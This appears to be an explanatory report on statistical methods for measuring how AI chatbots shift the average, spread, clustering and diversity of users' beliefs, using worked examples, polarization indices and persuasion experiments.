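# Measuring how one AI model changes the spread of beliefs across millions of users

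## What does an average effect leave out?

An AI model that talks with many people can shift their average opinion, and it can also change how far apart their opinions are. Studies of AI and belief usually report the shift in the average. The effect on the spread must be measured separately, and it becomes a practical question once very large numbers of people consult the same system.

At least two chatbots now have so many users that one percent of them is ten million people or more. Chatbots are programs that hold a conversation with a user, and they run on large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September, according to its maker's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, 2026). Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in the autumn, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to *Gemini app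 gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the company's results. The two figures can't be added to get a total, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people surely use both apps.

A chatbot can change its users' opinions on a question even when a study finds almost no change in the average. The average can stay the same if the chatbot draws users' opinions closer together, pushes them apart by equal amounts in each direction, or completely reverses the opinions of a small minority, some in one direction and some in the other.

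### Experiments and potential outcomes

To find out what a treatment does, researchers prefer a randomized experiment. They randomly assign each participant to a treatment group, which here uses the model, or a control group, which doesn't, and compare the two. The theory behind this comparison starts from potential outcomes, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) develops from first principles. For example, if people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 10, Y1 is the rating a person would give after using the model, and Y0 is the rating the same person would give at the same moment without it. The individual effect is Y1 − Y0.

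Nobody observes that difference, because each person either used the model or did not. Asking people before and after a conversation does not solve this. In Ding's example, a headache that goes away after an aspirin might have gone away anyway. Someone who rates a policy 6 before a chat and 7 afterwards might likewise have moved to 7 without the chat, after thinking again or seeing the news. The before-and-after difference equals the individual effect only if the rating would otherwise have stayed at 6, and no data on that one person can confirm that.

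Random assignment also matters. Ding simulates 500 patients for whom a treatment lowers the outcome by about half a point on average. If a doctor can foresee each patient's response and treats only those whom the treatment will not harm, the treated patients score 2.17 points higher on average than the untreated ones. If the doctor instead flips a coin to decide whom to treat, the difference is −0.55 points, close to the true average effect. People choose whether to use a chatbot, probably in part for reasons related to their opinions, so a simple comparison of users with non-users could be misleading in the same way as the first doctor's results.

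The notation relies on two unstated assumptions. The first is that a person's outcome does not depend on who else received the treatment. Ding's counterexample is the flu shot, which also protects the friends of the person who gets it. Opinions also spread between friends, but the arithmetic below ignores this interference. The second assumption is that the treatment is one definite thing. *Causal Inference* (2025) notes that obesity does not meet this condition, and Ding explains that a change in body mass is ambiguous because diet, exercise and surgery can all cause it, with quite different effects on health. "Using a chatbot" is nearly as ambiguous. Five minutes of questions about a tax bill and a year of daily conversation are different treatments, and an experiment on the first does not directly estimate the effect of the second.

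The average treatment effect is the mean of all the individual effects. Because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, a researcher can estimate it from two groups of different people without knowing any individual effect. Ding points out that this equality does not hold for medians. Suppose three people would give ratings of 1, 5 and 9 without the model and 2, 4 and 10 with it. Two of the three move up a point, so the median individual effect is +1, but the median rating falls from 5 to 4.

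That convenience largely explains why averages dominate. Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023), in *Causal quartets*, list it among several respectable reasons for focusing on averages. Another reason is sample size. Under some reasonable assumptions, a study needs 16 times as many participants to estimate how an effect differs between groups as to estimate the effect itself, so studies are often large enough to estimate only the average. But the average completely describes the individual effects only if the treatment does the same thing to everyone (Boileau, Zaki and colleagues, 2025, *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection*).

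### Four models with the same average effect

Different changes in users' beliefs can produce the same average effect, as a small made-up population shows. Without any model, half the users would rate a policy 3 and the other half 7, so the mean is 5. The standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Here it is 2, because every user is exactly 2 points from the mean.

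Model A changes nobody's mind. Model B moves everyone half a point towards 5, and model C moves everyone half a point away from 5. Model D has no effect on 98 percent of users. The other 2 percent, half from each camp, move to the end of the scale on their own side, from 3 to 0 or from 7 to 10.

| Model | Where users end up | Average effect | SD of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | half at 3, half at 7 | 0 | 2.0 |
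| B | half at 3.5, half at 6.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | half at 2.5, half at 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| D | 1% at 0, 49% at 3, 49% at 7, 1% at 10 | 0 | 2.1 |

An experiment that reported only the average could not distinguish these models, however many people took part, because a larger sample would only make the estimate of zero more precise.

Model D deserves a second look, because the SD does not do it justice either. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 looks trivial. Yet in a population of 1.2 billion, 24 million people would have moved three points and landed at an extreme. (Other measures pick up such tails better; they belong to "How can spread, clustering and diversity be put into numbers?")

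Gelman and colleagues make the same point with graphs of four sets of individual effects that all average 0.1. In the first, the effect is 0.1 for everybody. In the second, it varies between 0 and 0.2, so nobody loses. The third mixes large gains with large losses, and in the fourth the effect is zero for most people and large for a few. They also describe a doctor who planned a trial of a coronavirus drug on the assumption that it would raise survival by 25 percentage points. Each patient either survives or dies, so that figure can only be an average across patients. Among 1,000 patients, the drug could save 250 and make no difference to the rest, or it could save 350 and kill 100.

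Beliefs come in degrees, unlike survival, so a model could shift every user slightly. But an average shift of 0.05 on the 10-point scale might mean that every user moved too little to notice, or that one user in a hundred moved five points. These two findings call for very different levels of concern, and a study that happened to recruit few susceptible people could miss the second kind of effect.

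### Comparing whole distributions

The obvious remedy is to compare the full range of outcomes in the two groups. A distributional effect is any change the treatment makes to the distribution of beliefs. The standard formal version uses the share of people at or below each point y on the scale. If that share is F1(y) with the treatment and F0(y) without it, the distributional treatment effect at y is F1(y) − F0(y). *Estimating Distributional Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Byambadalai, Oka and Yasui, 2024) presents this measure alongside the average effect.

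Under model B, the share of users at 3 or below drops from 50 percent to zero, an effect of −50 percentage points at y = 3. Under model C, that share stays at 50 percent, but the share at 2.5 or below rises from zero to 50 percent. Under model D, the effect at y = 0 is +1 percentage point, which the average does not show at all. Quantile treatment effects instead measure the change at each percentile. For example, model B raises the 10th percentile from 3 to 3.5 and lowers the 90th from 7 to 6.5.

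Random assignment lets an experiment measure the model's effect on the distribution of beliefs, even though it never shows the effect on any individual. The treated group's beliefs show approximately how beliefs would be distributed if everyone used the model, and the control group's show the same if nobody did. Interference, where one person's use of the model affects another person's beliefs, makes both this comparison and the average effect unreliable.

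Two experiments outside AI show what distributional effects can add to an average. *Regression Adjustment for Estimating Distributional Treatment Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Oka, Yasui and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an experiment that nudged households to save water, and found that the nudges shifted consumption from high levels to moderate ones. In a health insurance experiment, coverage cut the probability of making no doctor visits by 6.6 percentage points and raised the probability of making three to six. The mean number of visits would not have shown where in the distribution the change occurred. For beliefs, this is often what we most need to know, because a policy's moderate opponents and its fierce ones may behave quite differently.

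### Why the spread grows or shrinks

Models B and C move every user by the same half point, yet one narrows the population and the other widens it. A short derivation shows where the difference comes from. By definition Y1 = Y0 + effect. A person's distance from the new mean is therefore the sum of two distances: how far Y0 lies from the old mean, and how far this person's effect lies from the average effect. Call them a and b. The square of their sum is a² + b² + 2ab, and averaging over everybody gives

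Var(Y1) = Var(Y0) + Var(effect) + 2 Cov(Y0, effect).

Var is the variance (the SD squared), and Cov is the covariance (the average of a times b). The covariance is positive when people who start high tend to move up relative to people who start low, and negative when the reverse is true. *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio* (Volkmann, 2020) derives the same identity for changes in patients' scores during a trial.

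In model B, every effect lies 0.5 from the average effect of zero, so Var(effect) is 0.25. Users at 3 start 2 below the mean and move up by 0.5, while users at 7 start 2 above it and move down by 0.5. Multiplying each user's starting deviation from the mean by their effect gives −1 in both groups, so the covariance is −1. The new variance is 4 + 0.25 − 2 = 2.25, and its square root is 1.5, as in the table. Model C has the same Var(effect) but a covariance of +1, so its variance is 4 + 0.25 + 2 = 6.25 and its SD is 2.5.

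Now suppose a model pushes each user half a point up or down at random, regardless of where they started. Var(effect) is still 0.25, but the covariance is zero, and the SD rises slightly to about 2.06. So the same amount of individual movement can produce an SD of 1.5, 2.06 or 2.5, depending on how the effect is correlated with people's starting points. Influence that varies from person to person but is uncorrelated with starting points always widens the spread, if only slightly. The spread can shrink only when people at the two ends respond differently, in ways that bring them closer.

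A uniform shift doesn't change the spread. If the model moves everyone up half a point, the variance and covariance of the effect are both zero, so the SD stays at 2 while the mean rises to 5.5. The mean and the spread can also change together. If a model draws everyone a quarter of the way towards 8, users at 3 move to 4.25 and users at 7 move to 7.25. The mean rises to 5.75 and the SD falls to 1.5, as under model B. Reporting only the average would show a modest persuasive effect in favour of the policy but leave out the 25% fall in the SD.

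### What the two distributions cannot settle

The identity also implies that if the spread differs between the treated and control groups by more than chance would produce, the effect must vary between people, because a constant effect would leave the spread unchanged. Boileau and colleagues build a statistical test on this fact. The test works even when researchers have not measured the traits that make some people respond more than others, which is useful for studying chatbots because nobody has a full list of those traits.

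Individual effects can vary even when the spread doesn't change. Suppose 5 percent of each camp in the made-up population switch sides, from 3 to 7 and from 7 to 3. One user in twenty has reversed their opinion, but the distribution stays the same, so the average effect is zero and so is the distributional effect at every point of the scale. In the identity, Var(effect) is 0.8 and twice the covariance is −0.8, so they cancel. Volkmann simulates a less tidy version with 10,000 patients, in which the average effect is zero and the spread is the same in both groups, although the individual effects vary as much as the untreated outcomes do.

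An unchanged spread can hide large individual changes. When the two groups have equal variances, the variance of the individual effects can be anywhere from zero to four times the control group's variance, according to *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed* (2022). It reaches the upper limit when the camps trade places completely. Everyone then moves four points, so the variance of the effects is 16, four times the control group's variance of 4.

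Boileau and colleagues expect that opposing changes in belief will rarely cancel exactly. Partial cancellation is more plausible. A model that tends to argue against whatever its user believes could convert some people on both sides, and many of those conversions would cancel out in the totals.

Individual effects are just as uncertain when the spread does change. For model B's result, Volkmann's bounds allow the SD of the individual effects to be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5 points. At the low end, each user moved half a point towards the middle. At the high end, users at 3 moved to 6.5 and users at 7 moved to 3.5, which produces the same final distribution. To choose between such accounts, an analyst has to assume something about how the effect depends on what each person would have believed without the model, and *Beyond Conditional Averages* (2022) classes that assumption as untestable with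 a single round of trial data. An experiment with model B's outcome would therefore establish that the spread of beliefs narrowed, but it would be only a plausible guess that each user moved slightly towards the middle.

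## How can spread, clustering and diversity be put into numbers?

A fall in the SD, such as the one under model B, means that people's opinions lie closer together overall, but it doesn't show whether the two camps have merged, whether supporters of different parties still disagree, or how many distinct positions remain. People use the word "polarization" for most of these things. *Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2016) separates nine senses of the word and gives a formula for each. In *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996) asked whether the "culture wars" had divided the American public and looked for four changes: opinions lie further apart, they gather around two peaks, opinions on different issues become more strongly correlated, and opinions line up more closely with identities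 such as party.

### Spread and shape

The variance (the SD squared) equals half the average squared difference between two people picked at random. In the made-up population with half the users at 3 and half at 7, two random users are equally likely to agree or to differ by 4 points. The average squared difference is therefore 8, and the variance is 4. The calculation uses only the distances between people, so populations with very different shapes can have the same SD.

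Compare that population with one in which 12.5 percent of people are at 1, 75 percent at 5 and 12.5 percent at 9. The mean is again 5 and the SD is again 2. But the first population consists of two camps with nobody in the middle, while in the second three-quarters of people hold the same view. Kurtosis picks up the difference:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ ÷ SD⁴

In the first population everyone is 2 points from the mean, so the kurtosis is 16/16 = 1, the lowest possible value. In the second, a quarter of people are 4 points away and the rest are at the mean, so the kurtosis is 64/16 = 4. A normal distribution (the bell curve) has a kurtosis of 3. DiMaggio and colleagues subtract 3 from the kurtosis, so on their scale the two populations score −2 and 1. They read a falling score as a sign that opinion is becoming flatter or more two-peaked.

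Kurtosis does not depend on how far apart the camps are. For two equal camps, it is 1 whether they are at 3 and 7 or at 4.9 and 5.1. It also works badly for camps of unequal size. If 79 percent of people are at 3 and 21 percent at 7, the kurtosis is about 3, the same as for a bell curve, even though nobody is between the camps.

Kurtosis is also misleading for Model D, which moved 2 percent of users to the ends of the scale. It rises from 1 to 1.44, which is usually read as slightly less polarization. The share of people at or near each end of the scale shows this kind of change more directly, rising from zero to 1 percent at both ends. The two shares should be reported separately because, as DiMaggio and colleagues point out, their sum does not distinguish a public split between two poles from one that agrees on a single pole.

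Even simple measures of distance can disagree. Bramson and colleagues use "spread" for the range from the lowest opinion to the highest, and measure "dispersion" by the average distance from the mean, without squaring. The three-position population has twice the range of the two-camp one (8 versus 4) but half the average distance from the mean (1 versus 2). Their SDs are equal because squaring gives extra weight to the few people at 1 and 9.

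### Camps without labels

In 1994 the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed an index meant to capture clustering directly. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, set out the reasoning behind it. Each person feels some antagonism towards everyone who thinks differently. That antagonism grows with the distance between their opinions (alienation) and with the number of people who share the first person's own opinion (identification). Adding it up over all pairs of people gives

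P = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ^(1+α) × pⱼ × |yᵢ − yⱼ|

where pᵢ is the share of people at position yᵢ. The parameter α sets how much group size matters. Esteban and Ray's assumptions allow values above 0 and up to about 1.6, and many empirical papers use 1. At α = 0, group size drops out and the index becomes a version of the Gini index of inequality.

With α = 1, each camp in the two-camp population contributes 0.5² × 0.5 × 4 = 0.5, for a total of 1. The three-position population scores 0.69. Two equal camps therefore score as more polarized than a large centre with two small fringes, although both populations have the same SD.

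The index's weakness is that it treats opinions as shared only if they are identical. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol take a population in three groups and move the middle group outwards, to positions very close to the two extremes. Most people would call the result more polarized, but the index falls for any α of 0.3 or more. Or suppose the camps at 3 and 7 each split in half, so that a quarter of people are at each of 2.9, 3.1, 6.9 and 7.1. Nobody has moved more than a tenth of a point, yet the index drops from 1 to 0.51, below the score of the population in which three-quarters of people agree. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol show that squaring the distances satisfies the same assumptions and corrects the ranking in their own examples. It doesn't correct the ranking here, because the split camps would score 2.0 and the population that mostly agrees would score 2.9.

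A survey's answer format can therefore change the result. People who would all tick "3" on an 11-point scale will scatter between 2.8 and 3.2 on a fine slider. An analyst can round the answers, but then the index depends on the rounding. *Polarization* (Duclos, Esteban and Ray, 2004) develops a version of the index for smooth distributions, which suits slider data better, and provides estimators for samples.

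### Parties and other known groups

When researchers know which group each person belongs to, they can compare the groups. The partisan gap, for example, is the absolute difference between the average views of two parties' supporters. It is easy to understand, but it does not show how much views vary within each party.

Splitting the variance brings that back in:

total variance = average variance within the parties + variance of the party averages

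For two parties of equal size, the between-party part of the variance is the square of half the gap between their averages. If the parties average 3 and 7 and the SD within each is 1, the within-party part is 1 and the between-party part is 4. The total variance is then 5, the total SD is 2.24, and party accounts for 80 percent of the variance. If a model then draws each party's supporters closer to their own party's average, so that the SD within each party falls to 0.5, the total variance falls to 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 and the total SD to 2.06, while the share of variance accounted for by party rises to 94 percent.

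The parties overlap far less than before. If opinions within each party follow a bell curve, the share of supporters on the other party's side of the midpoint falls from about one in 44 to about one in 30,000. The SD alone would suggest only that opinion had become more uniform, and the partisan gap doesn't reveal the change either, because it stays at 4 points. DiMaggio and colleagues argue that conflict between groups is most likely when the groups are far apart and each is united, because in a divided group nobody can claim to speak for everyone. They therefore track the kurtosis within each group alongside the difference in means.

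The gap between party averages can also grow while the population's opinions stay the same. If 60 percent of one party's supporters in the two-camp population are at 3 and 40 percent are at 7, with the reverse in the other party, the averages are 4.6 and 5.4, a gap of 0.8. If people then change parties to match their opinions until the split is 90 to 10, the gap grows to 3.2, even though nobody has changed their mind about the policy and the SD is still 2.

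American surveys show a similar contrast. DiMaggio et al. found little evidence of polarization over two decades, except in attitudes to abortion and in the differences between self-identified Republicans and Democrats. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) describe research in which opinion on many issues stayed stable or grew more moderate over forty years, while polarization was more systematic among partisans. An experiment on a chatbot should therefore record party before anyone uses the model, because otherwise a change in the gap between parties could reflect changes in party loyalty.

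The remaining item on the 1996 list requires questions about several issues. DiMaggio and colleagues imagine a public in which everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but chooses the side by flipping a coin. Each issue alone would look as polarized as possible, yet no lasting camps could form, because people who agreed on one issue would often disagree on the next. They use Cronbach's alpha to detect the opposite pattern. This statistic rises towards 1 as answers to different questions become more closely correlated. A study of a single policy can't show whether a model is making its users' opinions on different issues more correlated.

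### Counting positions

Diversity is different from distance. Ecologists measure the diversity of species with a family of measures called Hill numbers. The best known is the exponential of Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of people who hold position i. This gives the effective number of positions, which is how many equally popular positions would have the same entropy. Two equal camps give an effective number of 2, and a 90–10 split gives 1.38.

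The exponential of Shannon entropy is 2.09 for the three-position population, slightly more than the 2 for the two equal camps, although three-quarters of people in the three-position population agree. Other Hill numbers give different comparisons. Counting positions gives 3 for the three-position population and 2 for the two camps, while 1/Σpᵢ², which puts more weight on popular positions, gives 1.68 and 2. All three measures are valid, but they differ in how much a rare opinion counts.

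| Measure | Half at 3, half at 7 | 12.5% at 1, 75% at 5, 12.5% at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 4 | 8 |
| Average distance from the mean | 2 | 1 |
| SD | 2 | 2 |
| Kurtosis | 1 | 4 |
| Esteban–Ray index (α = 1) | 1 | 0.69 |
| Effective number of positions | 2 | 2.09 |

The effective number ignores how different the positions are. Camps at 4.9 and 5.1 count as two positions, just like camps at 0 and 10. The Vendi score corrects this by adding a measure of similarity. An analyst first rates the similarity of every pair of items, usually from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), and arranges the ratings in a table with one row and one column per item. Dividing the table by the number of items and computing its eigenvalues, a set of numbers that add up to 1 and summarise the table's structure, gives

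Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. For two equal camps with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the camps have nothing in common, the score is 2. At a similarity of 0.8 it is 1.38, and for identical views it is 1. *The Vendi Score* (2022) proves that the score equals the exponential of Shannon entropy when all the items are completely dissimilar, and *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the construction to the other Hill numbers.

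The score is only as good as the similarity ratings. It also can't exceed the number of items, so comparing 500 users with 5,000 non-users would be unfair unless the analyst drew samples of equal size.

### Measuring the diversity of texts

Much of the evidence on AI and belief consists of essays, posts and chat messages without ratings. Researchers usually convert each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity, and *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) defines the distance between two texts as 1 minus that cosine. Averaging this distance over all pairs gives the mean pairwise distance.

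Mean pairwise cosine distance is a variance. Liu and Shu (2026) explain in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that when every embedding has length 1, as is standard, it equals half the average squared Euclidean distance between texts. Like the SD, it can therefore give the same score to texts in two tight clusters as to texts scattered evenly.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures of this general kind in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They distinguish three aspects of diversity: the number of categories in a collection, how evenly the items are spread across them, and how different the categories are. They built collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that varied in only one aspect and checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. No measure responded to only one aspect. Mean pairwise distance, the most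 widely used measure, did well on artificial data, but its average correlation with the correct ranking was roughly half as high on real sentences. The Vendi score reached 0.77, and graph entropy, which treats the texts as a network, did best at 0.88.

Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance. It is less clear whether this advice applies to research on beliefs, because their categories were Wikipedia topics, while arguments about one policy share a topic but differ in their conclusions. The results for individual measures also changed with the embedding model. For example, mean pairwise distance reflected the number and evenness of topics poorly with one model and reasonably well with another.

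Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, took another route in a study of WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. They used language models to extract the concepts in each conversation and arranged more than five million of them in a tree, with specific concepts at the bottom and broad clusters at the top. Their measure, lineage diversity, starts with two concepts drawn at random from a set of messages and finds the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. Closely related concepts share a small branch, and unrelated ones meet only at the top. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B the number in that shared branch, then

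lineage diversity = (log T − log of the average of T/B) ÷ log T

Suppose the tree holds 10,000 concepts, and the smallest branch containing any two concepts from the messages holds 100. T/B is then 100, and with base-10 logarithms the score is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. The score would be 0 if every message repeated one concept (T/B = 10,000) and 1 if every pair met only at the top of the tree (T/B = 1).

The formula averages T/B before taking the logarithm, so closely related pairs dominate. Suppose the messages fall into two unrelated clusters of equal size, each filling a branch of 100. Half of all pairs meet only at the top, so the average of T/B is (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5. The score is 0.57, only slightly above the 0.5 for a single cluster, so a public split into two distant camps would look almost the same as a public in one camp. The measure also depends on which concepts people mention, not which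 side they take, so messages for and against gun control could count as identical. A falling score means that people are raising a narrower range of subjects, but not necessarily that their beliefs have converged.

### Measurement traps

A persuasive model can shrink the standard deviation (SD) of beliefs just by pushing people towards one end of the scale. Suppose half of a population is at 3 and half at 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a model makes everyone two points more favourable. The first half moves to 5, but the second can't go beyond 10, so the SD falls from 3 to 2.5 and a uniform shift looks like convergence. More generally, the largest possible SD on this scale is 5 when the mean is 5, but only 3 when the mean is 9.

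The steps along a scale may also be unequal. Suppose a survey codes four answers, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", as 1 to 4. If one camp moves from 1 to 2 and the other from 3 to 4, the SD stays the same. But if the step from "support" to "strongly support" is larger in people's minds than the step from "strongly oppose" to "oppose", the camps have moved apart. *Culture Wars and Opinion Polarization* (2001) raises this objection to the work of DiMaggio and colleagues. It reanalyses one of their survey questions on abortion with methods that use only the order of the answers, and finds little support for the increase in polarization they had reported.

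**Noisy answers.** People misread questions, click carelessly and answer differently on different days. If these errors are unrelated to what people believe, their variance adds to the variance of the beliefs. With a true SD of 2 and errors with an SD of 1, the measured SD is √(4 + 1) = 2.24. Noise also makes camps harder to detect. If the errors follow a bell curve, the kurtosis of the two-camp population rises from 1 to 1.72.

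Comparing two groups in an experiment does not necessarily remove the problem of measurement error. If the errors have an SD of 1 and the true SD falls by 25 percent, from 2 to 1.5, the measured SD falls by only 19 percent. Worse, a conversation about a policy might simply make people answer more carefully. If the SD of the errors fell from 1 to 0.5 while beliefs stayed the same, the measured SD would fall from 2.24 to 2.06, the same drop as in the two-party example, where supporters really did converge. One remedy is to ask each person two equivalent questions. If the errors in the two answers are independent, the covariance between the answers estimates the variance of the beliefs alone.

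**Style, length and topic.** Two texts can have similar embeddings for reasons that have little to do with what their authors think. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.852 between two chatbot responses that differ in content, length and presentation. Measured diversity also depends heavily on the choice of embedding. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with essays by language models on the same topics. With an embedding designed for meaning, the mean pairwise distance is 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the machine ones. With an embedding designed for style, it is 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the machine ones. It would be wrong to read the style result as a loss of ideas, because the machine essays vary in meaning about as much as the human ones.

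Text length alone can produce a false trend in similarity. In an earlier study, Liu found that conservatives' comments on the discussion site Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while liberals' comments changed much less. Liu and Shu then took 20,000 comments and cut each to its first 150 words and to its first 10. The longer versions were more similar to each other by 0.064, eight times the change Liu had reported. They also replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any group and any month, and the substitutes reproduced 81 percent of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals. When they compared only comments of similar length, they could no longer distinguish the difference from zero.

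Topics are harder to deal with. Liu and Shu found that comments from different discussions became more alike around major political events, while replies to the same post did not. People were probably discussing the same news, but not in the same way. One possible solution is to measure opinions more directly. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes a way to measure the variety of claims in a set of texts, using models trained to judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it.

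Researchers who choose a measure after seeing the data can often find one that shows the result they want. If a model had no effect and a team ran six independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 26 percent. Real measures overlap, so the true figure is lower, but they can also give opposite results. In the WildChat data, the political, moral and religious concepts in conversations with one family of models became more diverse over time according to lineage diversity, but less diverse according to an alternative measure based on depth in the same tree. Qiu and colleagues had developed the depth measure but dropped it as their main one because it was hard to interpret. They reported both sets of results.

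Choosing the measures in advance is the better protection. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) does this with a set of text measures, on the grounds that no single one captures diversity. For ratings, researchers could list in their plan the SD, the share of people near each end of the scale, and the within-party and between-party variances, and specify which of these decides the main question. Checking a finding with several statistical methods does not replace this step. Liu's original result held up under several methods, but all of them used the same flawed measure.

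## What can an experiment show about who was moved?

An experiment may find that a chatbot raised average support for a policy by three points on a 100-point scale, or that it left opinions further apart. Neither result identifies the people who changed their minds. Researchers can compare groups, search for traits that predict large effects, compare whole distributions, or test for a change in the spread. All of these methods rely on random assignment. They also require that there be no interference, which is hard to guarantee outside a survey (see "What can be measured on a live service?").

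### Groups and traits

The simplest method is to estimate the average effect separately in groups that the researchers named before the experiment, such as initial opponents and initial supporters of a policy. Chance alone decides who in each group talks with the chatbot, so the difference between treated and control averages is a sound estimate of that group's average effect. Comparing the groups can show that opponents moved more than supporters, but not why, because opponents may also be older or trust AI less, and nobody assigned those traits at random. The groups must also be based on something measured before the conversation, because analysts who grouped people by their final opinions would count opponents whom the chatbot had converted as supporters.

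Researchers should name in advance the groups they will compare, because they could choose from so many. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates. In Canada, the researchers checked whether the effect differed by any of 19 traits, including age, income and belief in God. Calculated as in the earlier example of six independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in 19 tests is about 62 percent.

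A conditional average effect is the average effect among people who share a combination of traits, such as women over 60 who distrust AI. Few studies have enough participants to compare every such combination directly. Causal forests, which Stefan Wager and Susan Athey developed, use machine learning to estimate these effects. An algorithm divides the participants in two, choosing the trait and cut-off that make the estimated effects in the two parts differ most. It repeats this within each part, forming a "tree". The algorithm uses separate portions of the data to choose the divisions and to estimate the effects, so that chance patterns that influenced the divisions don't also bias the estimates. The forest averages the estimates from many trees, each built from a random subset of participants.

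In the Canadian experiment, trust in AI was the most important trait in the forest, and participants with more trust showed larger effects. In the Polish experiment, the most important trait was age, and older participants showed smaller effects. Lin and colleagues label both analyses exploratory. The difference between the results is a reason to treat each as a hypothesis to test in the next study.

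A causal forest can find groups that respond differently without anyone specifying them in advance, but only if the traits that distinguish them were recorded. Opposite effects on people with the same recorded traits cancel out in their average, so the variation between these averages gives only a minimum for how much individual effects vary.

### Distributions and spread

Oka and colleagues point out that distributional and quantile effects don't require data on people's traits, so they can capture variation from unobserved causes. A useful variant is the probability treatment effect, which is the change in the share of people whose outcome falls within a given interval. For example, it would show whether a model increases the share of people who score between 9 and 10 on a ten-point scale.

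Quantile effects suit sliders better than scales with few answer options. Byambadalai and colleagues warn that these effects are well defined only for continuous outcomes. If 51 percent of the control group and 49 percent of the treated group answer 4 or lower on a seven-point scale, the median rises from 4 to 5, even though the share answering 4 or lower differs by only two percentage points.

Quantile treatment effects are also easy to misread. A rise at the 90th percentile doesn't mean that the people who would have been there without the model became more extreme, because others may have overtaken them. Kim, Su and colleagues (2026) stress the difference between a quantile treatment effect and a quantile of the individual effects in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*. The quantile effects do reveal the individual ones if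 treatment leaves everyone's place in the order unchanged, an assumption called rank invariance. A chatbot that argues against each user's position could easily violate that assumption.

A direct test for a change in variance answers a narrower question: did the model change how far apart people's beliefs lie? It compares the SDs of the two groups, usually as a ratio. The difficulty is in the margin of error. In a large sample of n people, the standard error of the logarithm of the SD is about

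√((kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4n)

The F-test assumes a kurtosis of 3, as in a bell curve. In the earlier made-up population, with three-quarters of people at 5 and the rest split between 1 and 9, the kurtosis is 4, so the F-test would give a false alarm about 11 percent of the time instead of 5. For two equal camps the kurtosis is near 1, and the test would be far too cautious. Analysts can avoid the assumption with a bootstrap, which recalculates the ratio in thousands of random resamples of the data.

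### Why individual effects stay hidden

As the made-up population showed, if the treated and control groups are each split evenly between 3 and 7, the chatbot may have moved nobody, or it may have moved everyone at 3 to 7 and everyone at 7 to 3. Every quantile effect is zero in both cases, and recruiting more people wouldn't reveal which had happened.

This limit even affects the precision of the average effect. Han and Wang (2026), in *Rerandomization for quantile treatment effects*, give the variance of the estimated average for the people in an experiment:

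V = S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀ − S²(effect)/n

Here S₁² and S₀² are the variances of ratings with and without treatment, n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups, n is their total, and S²(effect) is the variance of the individual effects. Analysts can't determine S²(effect) from any data, so they commonly drop the term that contains it and accept an interval that is somewhat too wide.

The two distributions do rule out some possibilities. Chen and Li (2024), in *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects*, describe work by Yanqin Fan and Sang Soo Park, who in 2010 studied the tightest bounds that follow from them. With F1(y) and F0(y) again standing for the shares at or below y with and without treatment, the lower bound is

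share who moved up by more than c ≥ F0(y − c) − F1(y), for every y

If 50 percent of people would be at 3 or below without the chatbot, and only 40 percent are below 7 with it, the chatbot must have moved at least 10 percent of people from 3 or below to 7 or above.

Suppose half of the control group is at 3 and half is at 7, while 40 percent of the treated group is at 3 and 60 percent is at 7. The average effect is 0.4 points. The share of people who moved up is between 10 and 50 percent, and the share who moved down is 10 percentage points smaller, so between zero and 40 percent. If the researchers assume that the chatbot moved nobody down, exactly 10 percent moved up.

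Bounds are often much wider than this. If both groups' ratings follow a bell curve and the treated mean is 0.1 SD higher, the share of people who moved up could be from 4 to 100 percent.

Experiments show more about who was moved when the outcome is yes or no and the effect is large. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested whether chatbots could persuade Americans that immigrants without legal status should be eligible for in-state college tuition. A conversation raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points compared with an unrelated video. Apart from sampling error, at least a fifth of participants must therefore be people who would support the policy after a conversation but not after the video. The share is higher if the chatbot also talked some people out of supporting the policy.

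### Counting the people who moved

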